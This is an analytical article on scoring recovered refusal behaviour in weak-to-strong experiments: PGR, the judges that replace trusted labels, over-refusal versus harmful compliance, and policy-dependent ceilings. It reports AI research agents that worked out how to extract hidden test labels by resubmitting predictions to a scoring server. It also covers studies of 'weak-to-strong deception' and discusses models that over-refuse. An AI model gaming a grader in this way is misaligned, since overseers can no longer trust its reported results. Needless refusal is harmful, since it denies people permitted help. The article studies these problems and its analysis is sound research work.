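# Measuring recovered refusal behavior in weak-to-strong experiments without a trusted grader

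## Weak-to-strong experiments and the trusted labels they assume

A weak-to-strong experiment trains a strong AI model on the output of a weaker one, then measures how much of the strong model's ability comes through despite the flawed training data. Researchers use these experiments to study, on a small scale, a problem they expect to face later, when people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they can no longer check. The weaker model takes the place of the people. Because the researchers have the correct answers, they can see where the strong model outperformed the weaker one and where it copied the weaker model's mistakes.

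The design comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which tested it on language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model used about ten million times as much compute in pretraining as the smallest. Later work has mostly kept the design, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates it almost unchanged.

### Three training runs and one ratio

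The experiment needs three models, each pretrained on a large body of general data and then fine-tuned (trained further) on one task.

1. The weak supervisor is a small model that the researchers fine-tune on trusted labels, meaning verdicts the experiment treats as correct. Papers often call these "ground truth" or "gold" labels. The researchers then run the weak supervisor on fresh examples and keep its answers, mistakes included.
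2. The student is a larger model that they fine-tune on those answers.
3. The ceiling model is the same larger model, fine-tuned on trusted labels instead. Burns and colleagues take its score to represent roughly "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

All three models then take the same test, and their scores go into a ratio called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

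In a side experiment on image recognition in the same paper, the weak supervisor, an older classifier called AlexNet, got 56.6% of test images right. The student got 64.2% and its ceiling model 74.9%, so the student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 0.415. A smaller student with the same supervisor got only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.578. The less accurate student has the higher PGR because the ratio compares each student with what the same model could have done under good supervision.

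A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its weak supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the ceiling model. Values outside that range are possible too. A negative PGR means the student ended up worse than its teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, mention exploding gradients, a breakdown in training, as one way to get there. A PGR above 1 means the student beat the ceiling model, which can happen because the "ceiling" is only the result of one particular training run and not a true upper limit. (All of this assumes that the ceiling model beats the weak supervisor. If it doesn't, the denominator turns negative and the ratio loses its usual meaning.)

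PGR is also more sensitive to student accuracy when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. In the AlexNet example, one more point of student accuracy adds about 0.05 to PGR. If the ceiling had been two points above the supervisor, the same point would have added 0.5. PGR can even fall while the student improves. Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, combined several weak supervisors to get better labels. The supervisor's score rose from 0.725 to 0.731 and the student's from 0.750 to 0.754, but PGR fell from 0.181 to 0.174 because the supervisor gained more than the student. A PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the supervisor, student and ceiling scores.

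### What the original experiments found

Training rewards a student for reproducing its teacher's answers, so it isn't obvious that the student should ever beat the teacher. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a strong pretrained model may already represent the task well, and that weak labels would then only need to point it toward the task. But when they wrote the weak supervisor's answer into every prompt, which made copying trivial, average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. In a separate test, they made weak labels by flipping correct ones at random, and the student clearly outperformed its labels. Random errors offer no pattern to learn, so the kind of mistake a supervisor makes matters as well as the number.

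Their main results cover three families of tasks.

| Task family | What the model produces | Trusted label | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (ethics, common sense, sentiment and others) | A yes-or-no classification | The dataset's stored answer | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors; often above 0.5 for the largest students | Median rises from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
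| Chess puzzles | A move, written as text | The stored best move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; can pass 0.4 when the two models are close in size | Training through models of intermediate size helps, most of all for large students |
| Reward modeling for ChatGPT | A preference between two replies | The human labeler's recorded choice | About 0.1; almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the replies adds roughly 0.1 to 0.2 |

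EleutherAI, a research group outside OpenAI that works with open models, also found consistent weak-to-strong generalization across 21 language datasets when a small Qwen model supervised Llama 3 8B. The method that produced the increase to 0.8 adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. Part of that method relies on knowing roughly how often each answer should occur, which Burns and colleagues say is practical only when there are few possible answers.

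Reward modeling is the task closest to safety training. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers use those scores to train the chatbot. Each test item consists of a conversation, two existing replies, and a record of which one a human labeler preferred. The model gets the item right if it scores the preferred reply higher. Burns and colleagues did not go on to train a chatbot against the reward model. The PGR of about 0.1 therefore describes agreement with recorded preferences, and nobody had to grade replies written by any of the three models.

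The same holds for some work that is explicitly about harm. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets harmlessness as its goal, but it tests whether models pick the preferred reply from stored pairs.

### Where the trusted labels enter

This design uses trusted labels to train the weak supervisor and the ceiling model, and then to score both models and the student. The student is trained without them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have such labels for tasks that people cannot evaluate, but they use them for scientific purposes.

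They also checked their methods against trusted labels many times during development, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language datasets. Such access can raise PGR. For example, stopping a student's training when its accuracy on trusted labels peaked increased PGR by around 0.05 on reward modeling and 0.15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. They call this "cheating" and don't count it as a valid method.

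Once the labels are in place, scoring takes almost no effort, and researchers can repeat it as often as they like. Wen and colleagues took advantage of this when they gave nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, the task of inventing better weak-to-strong methods. The agents sent predictions to a server that held the hidden labels and received a PGR for each submission. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They also worked out that they could extract the labels by changing the prediction for one test item, resubmitting, and checking whether PGR went up, since each PGR is simple arithmetic on the stored labels.

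Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, calls this a "crisp" task and contrasts it with "fuzzier" ones that are much harder to verify. It reports that one of the agents' methods produced no statistically significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training systems. Even a PGR near 1 is a result for one dataset and one pair of models. All three of the project's datasets (chat, math and code) were for binary classification.

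### Classifying a request and answering it

Suppose the test item is a request for bomb-making instructions. If the task is to say whether the request is harmful, the dataset already contains the correct label, and a program can compare it with each model's output. The same label works for every model and training run.

Now suppose the models have to reply. The weak supervisor might write a one-line refusal. The student might decline and then add some general chemistry, while the ceiling model might decline and suggest a safer topic. None of these replies existed when the researchers built the dataset. The stored label "harmful" still describes the request, but it doesn't determine whether a reply is acceptable, which depends on the policy the models should follow. For harmless requests, someone likewise has to check whether the model helped or needlessly refused. A retrained student will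 write different replies, so even a complete set of human verdicts on the old ones would no longer cover its output.

A program can grade generated text when there is one correct answer to match. The chess models in Burns and colleagues' study generate their answers, and a program can check each one against the puzzle's stored best move. Refusals can't be checked this way because an acceptable refusal can take any number of forms. Burns and colleagues left "complicated generative tasks" to future work.

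Researchers can write or vet a set of good replies in advance and use it to fine-tune the weak supervisor and the ceiling model, which are two of the three uses of trusted labels. They can't prepare the third, scoring the models' replies, in the same way.

Ye and colleagues' study contains both situations. For safety, their models sorted prompts into safe and unsafe, so the PGR of 0.181 above comes from counting correct answers. For toxicity, the models wrote continuations of a text, and an automated classifier called Perspective API rated how toxic each one was. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the weak supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. The paper reports a PGR of 0.373, but that is the share of the gap left to close. The recovered share, calculated from the three averages, is 0.627. The two are easy to confuse when lower scores are better. These averages don't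 show whether Perspective API rated the three models' writing equally well.

Recognizing a harmful request and refusing it are also separate abilities. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) presents the same harmful requests to models in several ways and separately measures detection, refusal, explanation and the harmfulness of the reply. A high PGR for spotting harmful prompts would therefore be weak evidence that the student had also recovered refusal behavior.

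The scoring problem remains even without a ceiling model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses a metric related to PGR called "safety headroom closed", the share of the distance from a baseline to a perfect benchmark score that a method closes. This saves a training run. The paper describes its benchmarks as objective, but testing whether a model gives in to manipulative prompts still requires grading what the model wrote.

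### The judges that replace stored labels

The judge is whatever does that grading, and the simplest judge is a keyword rule. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of ten phrases, such as "i cannot" or "i apologize". That rule counts a reply as a refusal even if it begins "I'm sorry you're dealing with this" and then gives full instructions, and it misses a refusal that just says "No."

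A safety classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, or to rate how harmful it is, as Perspective API does for toxicity. Reward models can also serve as judges. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) uses three of them to decide whether a corrected response is better than the original. A reward model's score has no natural cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable, so researchers have to choose one to compute a refusal rate.

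A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that grades replies according to written instructions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But the study measured agreement on the general quality of chat replies, which is a different task from judging whether a refusal follows a policy. Zheng and colleagues also expected single-answer scores, from which PGR is usually calculated, to shift more than side-by-side comparisons when the judge model changes.

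Human annotators can read and judge the replies themselves. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for preferences, but also "exceptionally slow and costly", so researchers often keep it for spot checks. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) compared its GPT-4 scores with scores from GPT-5 and, on a small portion, from human raters. GPT-5 tended to score slightly lower and people slightly higher, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. This supports conclusions about which method won, but PGR depends on the distances between scores, which can change even when the ranking does not.

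When a judge replaces stored labels, the formula for PGR stays the same, but each score becomes the share of replies that the judge accepted. That share can differ from the share that were actually acceptable, and the size of the error may vary across the three models. For example, the student may learn its supervisor's phrasing of refusals, while the ceiling model learns a different phrasing from the trusted responses. If the judge grades one phrasing more accurately than the other, PGR will change even if the models refuse exactly the same requests. The problem is to determine, without trusted labels for the replies, how much of a reported PGR reflects recovered refusal behavior and how much comes from the judge.

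## What counts as an acceptable response to a harmful or harmless request

For refusal behavior, PGR should use the acceptable-response rate, b, the true share of a model's responses that meet the policy the models should follow. Even a perfect judge would need to know what "acceptable" means, and studies of refusal use several definitions, so the same reply can be acceptable under one and unacceptable under another.

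### Five scores and three hard cases

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or promise an answer and never give one, so *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies replies by what they deliver. A reply is full compliance if it contains everything the user asked for, partial compliance if it contains a recognizable part, and non-compliance otherwise. Two of the paper's authors independently sorted 100 replies this way and agreed on every one, though both had helped write the definitions.

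Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on replies that explain why a request is dangerous but never say no. When asked how to blow up a house, one of these models warned about injury and the law and gave no instructions. This reply is non-compliance under Li and colleagues' definition, but a search for refusal phrases would miss it.

Output harmlessness is the share of replies that contain nothing unsafe. It can differ from the refusal rate because a model can avoid harm without refusing. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used a safety classifier, WildGuard, to label refusal and harm separately in replies to unsafe prompts. Among the replies that didn't refuse, the classifier labeled 62% as harmful. That share ranged from almost nothing to 89% when the reply's opening words were changed.

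*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower test, counting a reply as harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. Telling a would-be bomber to fill a bottle with water fails the last condition. A hateful rant in reply to the same request would be unsafe, but it wouldn't help anyone build a bomb. Because the test applies to each part of a reply, a reply that includes working instructions counts as harmful even if the rest of it is warnings.

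Over-refusal means declining a request that the policy says should be answered, and researchers measure it on harmless prompts. Partial refusals are harder to classify. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) counts them as over-refusal, a choice that can change the result of a comparison. *UpSafe°C* (2025) tested its safety method against ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless prompts that look risky. The model using the new method fully refused 30.1% of them, and the fine-tuned model 39.9%. Including partial refusals raises the figures to 39.8% and 40.9%, which narrows the gap from 9.8 percentage points to 1.1.

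A model can also answer a harmless request without being helpful. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) adds a measure called "useful compliance", which counts only replies that don't refuse and are both helpful and correct.

Compliance with a written policy is the share of replies, to harmful and harmless requests alike, that follow rules set in advance. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, an OpenAI study, split such a policy in two. A content policy sorts requests into categories, and a behavior policy assigns each category a type of response:

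- a hard refusal, with a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help
- a soft refusal, such as an empathetic reply to someone who asks about methods of self-harm
- compliance

The rules also cover style. Mu and colleagues rank a refusal that lectures the user below one that doesn't, even though both are harmless.

The five scores come apart on three hard cases.

| Score | Incoherent text | A refusal followed by safe help | Refusing every request |
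|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful prompts | Depends on whether the rule looks at content or wording | Usually a refusal | 100%, the best score |
| Harmlessness of the output | Harmless | Harmless | 100%, the best score |
| Usefulness to a harmful end | Not useful | Not useful | 0%, the best score |
| Over-refusal on harmless prompts | Usually not a refusal | Depends on how the study counts partial refusals | 100%, the worst score |
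| Compliance with a written policy | Unacceptable if the policy requires a sensible reply | Depends on the policy | Can be perfect on harmful prompts, fails on harmless ones |

Incoherent text complicates weak-to-strong experiments because failed training can produce a student that writes only gibberish. Such a student would look harmless, would be of no use to a criminal, and might never "refuse" a harmless request. Of the five scores, only compliance with a written policy can be b, since b is the share of responses that meet a policy. The other four measure parts of that compliance.

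### A student that gains on harmful prompts and loses on harmless ones

Suppose researchers test their models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and a perfect judge applies the policy. The weak supervisor responds acceptably to 60 of the harmful prompts and 90 of the harmless ones, the student to 80 and 60, and the ceiling model to 90 and 95. The last column of the table replaces this student with one that refuses everything, under a policy that accepts a plain refusal of any harmful request.

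| Prompts | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | Student's PGR | PGR if the student refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60% | 80% | 90% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Harmless | 90% | 60% | 95% | −6 | −18 |
| Average of the two rates | 75% | 70% | 92.5% | −0.29 | −1.43 |

In an experiment with only harmful prompts, the student would appear to recover two thirds of the gap, and a model that refuses everything would appear to beat the ceiling. When harmless prompts are included, both models do worse than the weak supervisor.

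The −6 is so extreme because the ceiling model is only five points better than the weak supervisor on harmless prompts. Averaging the two PGRs would give −2.67, mostly because of that small gap. Averaging the rates first instead weights each PGR by the size of its gap. The student gains 20 points on harmful prompts and loses 30 on harmless ones, a net loss of 10 against a total gap of 35, which gives a PGR of −0.29.

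The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because a student can learn to refuse too much from the form of its training responses. Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on safety examples that each began with a stock refusal, followed by an explanation. The model then complied with only 39% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which sound dangerous but are not. When they removed the stock refusal and kept the explanation, compliance rose to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. A weak supervisor that produces stock refusals could likewise teach its student to refuse too much, even if the supervisor refuses exactly the right requests.

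### How the two errors vary across real models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They define over-refusal as the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt, and harmful compliance as the probability that it produces unsafe content in response to a toxic one. A language-model judge sorted each reply into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Some of their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark built around borderline requests, are below.

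| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen does well on both measures, Airavata does badly on both, and the other two models each have one large error. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two errors was −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that safety is two-dimensional and that a model's refusal rate is almost no help in predicting its tendency to comply with harmful requests.

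With only 21 models, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. The models also differ in their developers, training data and quality, which could hide a trade-off within each model. Mu and colleagues found such a trade-off when they held the model fixed and changed the ratio of prompts to refuse to prompts to answer in training. Safety and over-refusal rose and fell together. Weak-to-strong experiments resemble that setup more closely, because the student and the ceiling model start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the responses they learn from. The near-zero correlation is therefore a good reason to measure both errors, but it isn't evidence that a student can reduce one without increasing the other.

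Over-refusal also depends on the test prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the benign prompts in OR-Bench but 4.22% of those in XSTest. Al Hasan and Biswas report that behavior is fairly stable within model families. On another benchmark, ToxiGen, the over-refusal rates of three Qwen generations were between 2.7% and 3.3%, but those of three Llama generations varied more, at 6.6%, 17.1% and 8.6%.

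The choice of judge mattered much more for harmful compliance than for over-refusal. When Al Hasan and Biswas repeated the grading with a second judge, the two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. None of the three categories fits incoherent text. If the judge classified it as safe compliance, a model that wrote only gibberish would score zero on both errors.

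### One number or two

A single combined score gives researchers a way to rank dozens of training methods, and PGR is itself a single number. The combined score also prevents a model that refuses everything from looking like a success. In the worked example, it avoids dividing by a five-point gap.

Mu and colleagues combined the two rates into what they call an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of replies that aren't unsafe and the share of answerable requests that the model doesn't refuse. A harmonic mean is low whenever either rate is low. Human evaluators gave these results for three versions of a large model:

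| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human-labeled safety data added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules graded by a language model | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The second model would rank first on safety alone, even though it refuses about 15% of legitimate requests. The third has the highest F1 and is probably the one most developers would want.

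But F1 also ranks the first model, which had no safety data, above the second. According to an automated grader, the first model avoided unsafe content only 69% of the time on a separate set of unsafe prompts from real users, compared with 99.8% for the second. Whether a few percent of unsafe replies is better or worse than 15% needless refusals depends on what the model is for and how much damage each mistake does, and the F1 formula includes neither.

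In a weak-to-strong experiment, the choice of weights can change the sign of the result. Let w be the weight on harmful prompts in the worked example, with 1 − w on harmless ones. Then

PGR = (20w − 30(1 − w)) / (30w + 5(1 − w))

With equal weights, this value is −0.29. It is 0 at w = 0.6 and 0.4 at w = 0.8, so the same 200 replies can support a claim of recovery or damage, depending on w.

The result also depends on the formula. Mu and colleagues' F1 gives the student a PGR of −0.17. Kim and Kim also report an F1, but theirs treats compliance as the thing to detect. It combines precision (the share of answered requests that were harmless) with recall (the share of harmless requests that the model answered), and gives a PGR of −0.80. A model that complied with all 200 requests would score 0 on Mu and colleagues' F1 and 0.67 on Kim and Kim's.

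Al Hasan and Biswas argue that any single-number summary discards information needed to characterize a model. One alternative is to call a model better only if it reduces one error without increasing the other, which is called a Pareto improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. Its main safety metric is the share of responses that the company's policies don't disallow, and a separate chart plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. By the Pareto standard, the student in the worked example is neither better nor worse than its weak supervisor, which is an accurate description of the result but less convenient than a PGR.

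The case for reporting two rates is stronger, because readers can calculate a combined score from them but can't recover the two rates from a combined score. A combined PGR is still useful for choosing between methods if the researchers fix the weights before they see the results, so that they can't pick the weights that make their method look best.

### Safe-completion training changes the target

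So far, a harmful prompt has mostly been one that a model should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from that idea when it trained GPT-5. Refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's intent and then either answer fully or decline. The paper shows how this can fail, using two versions of a question that ask for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. OpenAI's earlier o3 model refused the version that sounded suspicious and fully answered the other.

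Safe-completion training judges the output instead. The model can answer directly, give only general information that stays within the policy, or decline and suggest something constructive. During reinforcement learning, each response receives the reward

r = h × s

where s is safety and h is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A serious policy violation has s = 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal and a relevant alternative. Suppose a bare refusal gets h = 0.1 and a refusal with good alternatives gets h = 0.7. If both are perfectly safe, their rewards are 0.1 and 0.7, even though a refusal rate would count them as identical.

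To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They sampled four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. An automated grader marked every reply as safe or unsafe under the relevant policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. Its helpfulness score on malicious prompts was more than one point higher.

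Some of that last gain follows from the scoring. The grader's instructions give 1 point to a bare refusal and 3 to a reply with helpful alternatives, and the new training rewards such alternatives. Human reviewers provide a more independent check because they saw neither the policy nor the names of the models. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-training replies. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-training reply more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by similar margins, but those two models differ in much more than safety training.

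Refusal rate could badly distort the results of a weak-to-strong experiment if the policy accepts either a refusal or safe general information in response to a harmful prompt. Suppose each model is tested on 100 harmful prompts. The weak supervisor refuses 60 and gives harmful answers to 40. The student refuses 80 and gives harmful answers to 20. The ceiling model refuses 50, gives safe general information on 45 and fails on 5. Under the policy, the three models score 60, 80 and 95, so PGR is 0.57. Scored by refusal rate, they get 60, 80 and 50, which makes the best model look like the worst and gives a PGR of −2.

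### Why the ceiling model depends on the policy

A ceiling model for refusal behavior is trained on responses that somebody considered acceptable, and a different policy would have produced different responses. Its score is therefore not well described as roughly the strong model's knowledge of a task, which is how Burns and colleagues could describe their ceiling score.

The acceptable response to a request can change with the policy, as it did at OpenAI. Under its earlier policy on illicit behavior, a model refused if the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the newer policy, the test is whether the reply would make harmful action materially easier, so a question about the methods car thieves use most effectively can now get a broad overview. Ceiling models trained under the two policies would know the same things about car theft, but the one trained under the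 old policy would refuse the question and the other would answer it in general terms. Each would be correct under its own policy, though the refusal could count as over-refusal under the new one.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) formalize this dependence for safety labels in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They describe a request by its safety category and severity, and treat the policy as a function that maps the pair to "safe" or "unsafe", so a request has no correct label without a policy. Their example is a question about alcohol, which is unsafe under the norms of many Arabic-speaking countries and unremarkable elsewhere. Policies also vary by user. The GPT-6 Astra card describes stricter limits for people under 18 on sexual content, eating disorders and several other subjects.

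The same applies to b, and therefore to PGR. Researchers have to grade all three models under the same policy, and the trusted responses used to train the weak supervisor and the ceiling model should follow it too. (The classification experiments also depended on a policy, but the people who labeled the dataset had already applied it.)

Changing the policy can change many verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had language-model judges assess records of AI agents' actions twice, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one that covered the same risks. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the share would probably be smaller on ordinary data.

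A written policy reduces disagreement among annotators but doesn't eliminate it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by misunderstanding the task, by ambiguous rules and by differing values. A common misunderstanding is to label the whole conversation when the instructions ask only about the model's reply. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tries to prevent this with a rule that a risky question alone should never count against a model. A ban on "offensive language" is ambiguous if it doesn't mention quotations used for teaching. Majority voting produces a single label in all three cases, but misunderstandings call for better training, ambiguous rules for clearer wording, and differing values for a decision about whose values should count.

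Policies also change over time. OpenAI called its main safety metric "not_unsafe" in the system card for GPT-5.6 and "safe completion rate" in the one for GPT-6 Astra. The later card warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable because policies, graders and datasets have changed. Researchers would face the same problem if they compared a ceiling score from an old experiment with the score of a student graded under a newer policy. They would need to regrade the old ceiling model's replies and, if the trusted responses no longer met the policy, train a new ceiling model.

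## What studies have used in place of trusted labels

Researchers who apply the weak-to-strong design to safety have handled grading in two ways. Some keep a task with stored labels, such as sorting prompts into safe and unsafe or picking the better of two existing replies. Others have their models write replies, then score those replies with a classifier, a reward model, GPT-4 or human raters.

*Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) used stored labels. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) and *MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) graded generated replies. Ye and colleagues ran one experiment with each method.

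| Experiment | Weak supervisor and student | Data | What the score measures | Ceiling model? | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, safety | GPT-2 small; GPT-2 medium | AdvBench, S-Eval and safe prompts from ChatGPT | Accuracy at spotting unsafe prompts | Yes | 0.181 |
| Ye and colleagues, toxicity | GPT-1 and GPT-2 | RealToxicityPrompts | Perspective API's rating of generated text | Yes | 0.627 |
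| Yang and colleagues | Pairs of models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-70B | CAI-Harmless | Accuracy on stored pairs of replies | Yes | Accuracies appear only in charts |
| Osooli and colleagues | Llama models | PKU-SafeRLHF, HH-RLHF | Confidence on stored pairs of replies | No | None |
| Tao and Li | OPT-125M; models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters | HH-RLHF | Ratings of generated replies by reward models and GPT-4 | Yes | Probably close to 1 |
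| Lyu and colleagues | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters; Llama2-70B | HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF | Ratings of generated replies by a reward model, GPT-4 and people | No | None |

Of these six experiments, only the toxicity test, which is not about refusals, has printed scores for text from the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model. Readers can therefore calculate a complete PGR for generated text only for that test.

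### Accuracy on stored labels

Ye and colleagues' safety test is binary classification, although they criticize earlier work for studying that instead of practical safety tasks. They used 6,421 unsafe prompts and 5,047 safe ones, so a program that called every prompt unsafe would be right 56% of the time. The supervisor was right 72.5% of the time, the student 75.0% and the ceiling model 86.3%.

The safe prompts also make the test less informative about over-refusal. The existing datasets didn't contain enough safe prompts, so Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT for "safe and useful prompts" and got requests such as one to explain the importance of the World Bank. A model can learn to separate these from harmful requests without learning how to handle a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

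PGR fell when Ye and colleagues combined several supervisors by voting, but this fall reflects a difference of only two prompts per thousand between the supervisor's gain and the student's. That difference is too small to show whether voting helps or hurts recovery.

Yang and colleagues used pairs of stored replies, one preferred and one rejected, and trained models to favor the harmless one. They split the data into three sets of 4,000 pairs: one with trusted labels for the supervisor and the ceiling model, one for the supervisor to label, and one for testing. In some runs the models learned to output a score for each reply, as a reward model does. In others the researchers fine-tuned the models as chatbots and compared how likely each model was to produce the two replies. The second test uses a confidence score:

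C = σ(ℓ(preferred reply) − ℓ(rejected reply))

Here ℓ is the average log-probability the model gives to the tokens (words or parts of words) in a reply, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If ℓ is −1.0 for the preferred reply and −1.2 for the rejected one, C is σ(0.2), or about 0.55. A value of C above 0.5 counts as correct.

This score needs no judge, but it doesn't measure what the model would write. A model could find both stored replies very unlikely and produce something else. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks how to steal electricity. The rejected reply lists methods, and the preferred one suggests assistance programs and other legal ways to get affordable energy. A student trained only for harmlessness had a C of 0.53 on this pair. A student also trained for helpfulness had a C of 0.30, meaning it gave the list of methods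 a higher average likelihood than the safe reply. That is a reason to worry about what the second student would write, but nobody graded an answer from it.

Yang and colleagues mainly study what they call weak-to-strong deception. They take the examples that a student gets right when trained for harmlessness alone but wrong when it also has a conflicting goal. The deception score is the share of those examples on which the ceiling model is confident of the right answer (C of at least 0.75) and the supervisor isn't. The electricity example qualifies, because the ceiling model had a C of 0.99 and the supervisor 0.43. In the reward-modeling runs, scores were around 0.2 or higher and sometimes exceeded 0.5.

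"Deception" is a strong word for this measurement, which shows where errors occur but not why. Yang and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They also found such errors in students without a conflicting goal, and they say the cause could be a higher proportion of wrong labels on examples the stronger model can answer correctly.

The accuracy results depend on the training method. In reward modeling, the student usually beat its supervisor. With SimPO, a method that trains a chatbot directly on preferred and rejected replies, students trained by the two smallest GPT-2 supervisors did worse than their supervisors. Performance gap recovered (PGR) would be negative for those students, assuming the ceiling model beat the supervisor. Both methods used the same dataset, so even with perfectly reliable scoring, the answer to whether harmlessness carries over from weak to strong models can differ by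 training method.

The source of the trusted labels is also unclear. Yang and colleagues say humans chose the preferred replies, but for the dataset they cite the *Constitutional AI* paper, whose subtitle is "Harmlessness from AI Feedback". If an AI model chose the preferred replies, the trusted labels themselves came from an AI judge.

Osooli and colleagues apply the same kind of confidence score to human preference labels. They trained Llama supervisors and students in all four combinations of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their metric, "blind-spot deception", is the share of a student's errors on which the student is confidently wrong (C below 0.25) and the supervisor is unsure (C between 0.25 and 0.75). On PKU-SafeRLHF, this share was 0.002 when both models had supervised fine-tuning and 0.457 when both had reinforcement learning. On HH-RLHF, the highest share was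 0.162, with a supervisor trained by supervised fine-tuning and a student trained by reinforcement learning.

Osooli and colleagues present it as an advantage that their metric needs no ceiling model, and this does save a training run. But the metric still needs human labels to identify the errors, and because it measures a share of errors rather than their number, a student could halve its total errors and get a worse score.

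The best predictor of blind-spot deception was how much the student's confidence varied across examples, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over eight combinations of training method and dataset. Some of that correlation is probably built into the definition, because a student whose confidence always stays near 0.5 can't be confidently wrong. When both models had supervised fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF, the student's confidence had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so values below 0.25 would be rare whatever the student had learned. The standard deviation was about 0.30 when both models had reinforcement learning.

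### Toxicity ratings of generated text

In Ye and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the models wrote continuations, which Perspective API rated on a scale from 0 to 1. The PGR of 0.627 comes from the average ratings.

Perspective API, which graded the outputs, also filtered the training data. The dataset came with the classifier's ratings, and Ye and colleagues used text rated below 0.5 as the trusted responses for training. If the classifier tends to miss a certain kind of insult, training text with that insult would pass the filter, the ceiling model could learn to produce it, and the classifier would miss it again when grading the output. A low toxicity rating for the ceiling model can't reveal errors of this kind.

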